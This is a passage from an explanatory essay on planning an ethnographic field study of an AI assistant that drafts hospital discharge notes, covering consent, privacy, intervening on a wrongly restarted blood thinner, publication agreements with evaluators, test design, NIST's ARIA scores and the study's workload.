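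The observer can't promise complete confidentiality. A court could demand his notes, as one demanded OpenAI's conversation logs, and he will speak up if he sees a patient in danger. The consent form has to explain both exceptions in plain words, even though some nurses will then tell him less.

### What goes into the notebook

The observer never writes down patients' names, bed numbers or dates of birth, or anything he overhears about a nurse's health or marriage. He also doesn't time individual nurses. The hospital might like those figures, but collecting them would turn the study into a performance review, and the staff would be right to stop talking to him.

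The ethnographer identifies each nurse in his notes by a code, such as N7. He types the notes up the same day on an encrypted laptop and doesn't paste them into a commercial chatbot. He keeps the list linking codes to names on paper in a locked cabinet at his university, and destroys it once the deadline for withdrawing from the study has passed.

Codes protect nurses from strangers much better than from colleagues. Each ward has one manager, so a quotation from "a ward manager" could come from only two people, and colleagues will guess which. The observer can write "a senior nurse" instead, or move an event from Tuesday to Thursday, and tell readers that he has changed such details. But he mustn't change anything the finding depends on. Moving a night-time mistake to the afternoon, for example, would hide that only two nurses were on duty.

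Participants should read the passages about themselves before any manager does. They will catch factual errors, and some will want to remove things that are true but unflattering. The observer should correct the errors and discuss the rest with them. If he and a nurse still disagree about what an event meant, he can print her interpretation beside his own.

### Seeing danger

On the ninth day, a patient on the surgical ward is about to go home. The surgeons stopped his blood thinner before the operation and want him to stay off it for another ten days. The assistant's draft lists it among the medicines to continue because it was on his admission list and only one line in the surgeon's notes mentions the pause. The ward's regular nurses know to check for this, but the agency nurse covering the shift doesn't, and she is about to sign the draft.

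The observer should tell her immediately, because the patient could bleed. He should then tell the nurse in charge and record that he intervened, so that nobody later counts this as a mistake the ward caught itself.

Other problems are less urgent. If he learns that several earlier drafts had the same fault, he tells the hospital's patient-safety lead that day without naming any nurse. Clumsy wording can wait until the end of the study. He and a clinician agree on these thresholds beforehand, and the consent form describes them so nurses know when he would break a confidence. Schwartz and colleagues also want participants to receive a code of conduct that explains the system's known faults and how to report harm.

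The observer may not recognise every clinical mistake, so the research team should include a pharmacist or nurse from outside the two wards. The observer can phone this colleague during a shift, and the colleague reads his typed notes every evening.

### What consent solves and what it costs

A company can't realistically ask millions of users about each use of their conversations, so it relies on techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise to what it publishes. In a field study, a nurse knows who the researcher is and what he will do with his notes. She can let him observe one scene and refuse the next. He can ask her why she deleted a paragraph, which he could never do with an anonymous log, and she can correct his misunderstandings.

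Requiring consent means that an observer sees only the people and places that agree to take part. A hospital that suspects its AI assistant is failing may not invite him. Within a ward, suppose half the nurses sign drafts without reading them, and 40% of those nurses agree to take part, compared with 90% of the nurses who read them. Then only about 31% of his participants sign drafts unread, and that share could fall further if nurses change their behaviour while he watches.

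Hospital software can help detect whether nurses behave differently when observed. With staff agreement, the hospital could supply each ward's median time between opening a draft and signing it, for the month before the study and for the shifts observed. If the median was 20 seconds before the study and 90 seconds during those shifts, the observer mostly saw the nurses' best behaviour. If it barely changed, he has more reason to trust what he saw. The software can't show whether a nurse was reading during those 90 seconds, so direct observation is useful too.

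### Who may publish and who may redact

The hospital and the observer also need to agree on who controls the results. AI companies have recently reached similar agreements with outside evaluators, though those evaluators study the laboratories rather than users. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

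In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. When companies release new models every few months, a long delay could do as much damage as a redaction.

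A right to redact is much weaker than a veto if it covers only a short list of subjects and readers can tell that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of an Anthropic risk report. METR read a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, and it tries to tell readers wherever its conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

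The ward study could borrow these terms. The hospital gets 30 days to point out factual errors and to remove anything that identifies a patient or exposes a security weakness, but it can't remove a finding because it's embarrassing. The company that supplies the assistant can correct facts but can't remove anything, and the published study states how many passages the hospital cut. Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and the observer should likewise have no stake in the supplier.

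### From a stopped medicine to a test

The observer now knows that drafts sometimes restart medicines that a doctor has stopped, and that the ward relies on a habit temporary staff haven't learnt to protect against this. To make these findings useful elsewhere, the observer has to turn them into something other people can measure.

In CIRCLE's six stages, evaluators ask people in a setting what worries them, plan a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to whoever has to decide, and keep monitoring. The most useful step for the ward is turning a worry into a behaviour that someone can count. Schwartz and colleagues describe a school that fears its teachers rely too much on a chatbot. They define the worry as teachers deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement, then suggest counting how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what the lesson was meant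 to teach. On the surgical ward, the worry is that nurses trust the draft's list of medicines, so evaluators could count how often a nurse opens the surgeon's notes before signing.

The same observation can also become a test. A pharmacist writes 40 fictional patient records in which a doctor has paused a medicine, and varies where the pause is recorded, such as in a surgeon's note, a scanned letter or the drug chart. A draft passes if it lists the medicine as paused and gives the restart date. The test also needs perhaps 20 records with no paused medicine, because otherwise an assistant that listed every medicine as paused would get full marks. The hospital can run all 60 records whenever the supplier updates the model.

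To count real cases, the hospital adds "draft restarts a stopped medicine" to its incident form. It has to specify whether a case counts if a nurse corrects the draft before signing. In the Matching Michigan intensive care units, honest staff easily ended up counting different things under the same heading.

A trial can then test a remedy, such as a screen that makes the nurse confirm every stopped medicine. The outcome is the share of signed notes that wrongly restart one. Suppose this share is 4% and the hospital hopes to halve it. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

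$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

notes. It needs more if the hospital randomises nurses instead of notes, because notes by the same nurse tend to resemble one another. If each ward discharges 30 patients a week, six weeks yields only 360 notes, so this has to be a separate and longer study.

### Complaints that are harder to score

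Nurses may also say that a draft "sounds wrong" without being able to explain why. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* shows one way to investigate such a complaint. Researchers at Google asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India for prompts that would produce images of their own cultures. Each person judged the resulting images alone and then joined a discussion of about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define what makes a representation good. They derived five categories from what people said, and each has a plausible equivalent on the ward.

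| Category | Complaint in the workshops | Possible equivalent in a discharge note |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly | A wrong dose |
| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka never included beaches or railway stations | No date for the follow-up visit |
| Specificity | Clothing in a picture of Pakistan looked more Arab | Standard advice that ignores the type of operation |
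| Coherence | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship | Cooking tips for someone who lives in a nursing home |
| Connotation | Every man in the pictures of Pakistan had a beard | Wording that seems to blame the patient for falling ill |

The hospital could run a smaller version with eight nurses, who mark up invented drafts alone and then spend three hours comparing their marks. An automated marker could fairly easily check for wrong doses and missing dates. It could catch the cooking tips only if the test record mentioned the nursing home. The hospital would probably have to keep asking nurses about wording that sounds like blame.

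Some judgements may never fit into a marking scheme. Several workshop participants could say only that an image had "a vibe", which is close to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Others disagreed about what they wanted. One woman in Pakistan thought images should show the traditional clothes that most women wear, while another participant wanted at least one picture in four to show a modern woman. An average rating would hide that disagreement. If some nurses prefer short notes and others prefer full ones, the test should accept either, or the hospital should decide which it wants.

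The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to scale. They studied only images and left it to future work to show how developers could use the results, so nobody yet knows whether such workshops lead to better models.

### What the testing programmes have done so far

NIST has gone furthest in combining different kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications helped people plan meals, plan trips or learn about a television series without spoilers. NIST tested each kind of application with scripted prompts, with people trying to make it break its rules, and with people using it normally.

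NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk of unreliable answers.

| Type of test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| People trying to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| People using it normally | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The overall score for each application is the highest number in its column. The scripts made the trip planner and television guide look safer than ordinary use did, and made the meal planner look much riskier. Part of the difference arises because the scores for ordinary use average the annotators' labels with users' own ratings, while the scores for scripted prompts use only the annotators' labels. But the pattern remains with the annotators' labels alone, which give ordinary use scores of 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56.

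This is useful evidence that one kind of test can't replace another, though it is only a pilot. The meal planner's script had just eight prompts, so a few bad answers could have raised its score a lot. NIST also warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task.

NIST's definition of field testing refers to regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions", and ARIA's ordinary users weren't at work or in their own kitchens. Afterwards a questionnaire asked them how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody went to see whether they did. The transcripts had gaps too. In 111 of the 741 judgements annotators made before calibration, they couldn't tell whether an application had broken one of its rules.

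NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025 and says that ARIA isn't meant for certification. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

CIRCLE is still a plan, and its classroom example is invented. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, adds activities for preparing field tests under the same framework.

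*Real-World AI Evaluation* describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which is also mostly a proposal. FRAME would give thousands of people realistic tasks online and record whether they used the AI, ignored it or overrode its advice. Organisations could then compare systems on measures such as how much rework they cause. The white paper reports no trial results and leaves the formulas for these measures until later. Sponsors would pay for studies and suggest questions, but Virginia State University's policies would govern the methods and publication.

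FRAME would study hospital work outside a hospital by recreating it for a panel of qualified nurses. With no real patients present, most of the difficulties with bystanders would disappear. But the designers could recreate only what they already knew about. If they didn't know that a surgeon's note might be the only record of a paused medicine, they would give their imaginary patients complete drug charts, and the panel would never meet the problem. The observer could supply that detail, and the designers could then test several hundred nurses to find out how many miss it, which he can't learn from two wards.

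### How much work it takes

The estimates below cover the whole study except the later trial. They assume four visits a week, split between the wards, with some on nights and weekends.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agreements and ethics application | 80 |
| Recruiting staff and asking for consent | 40 |
| Observing, 24 visits of 5 hours | 120 |
| Typing up notes | 120 |
| Coding notes, with a second reader | 100 |
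| Workshop, test cases and incident category | 100 |
| Writing the study and checking passages with staff | 80 |
| Total | 640 |

That is 16 weeks of full-time work, plus the wait for the ethics committee's reply. The workshop takes another 24 hours of nurses' time. Sixty hours of observation per ward is fairly normal, since the fieldworkers in Matching Michigan averaged about 48 hours per unit.

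The paperwork is the easiest part to shorten. A second hospital could reuse the agreements and consent forms, which might save 50 of the 80 hours. A language model running on the university's own computers could suggest first labels for the notes and write variations on the pharmacist's test cases. This might save another 80 hours, although people would still have to check the labels and the variations. The model shouldn't expand the observer's jottings into full notes, because he might later mistake invented details for his own memories.

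Halving the observation would save 120 hours of visits and typing, about a fifth of the total. But the hospital would lose the later weeks, when nurses have had time to get used to the observer and are more likely to show him what they do with their phones. It would be better to keep the six weeks and make later studies short. After a software update, the hospital can run the 60 test cases overnight, and the observer can return for three visits to each ward, which would take him about 60 hours, including typing.
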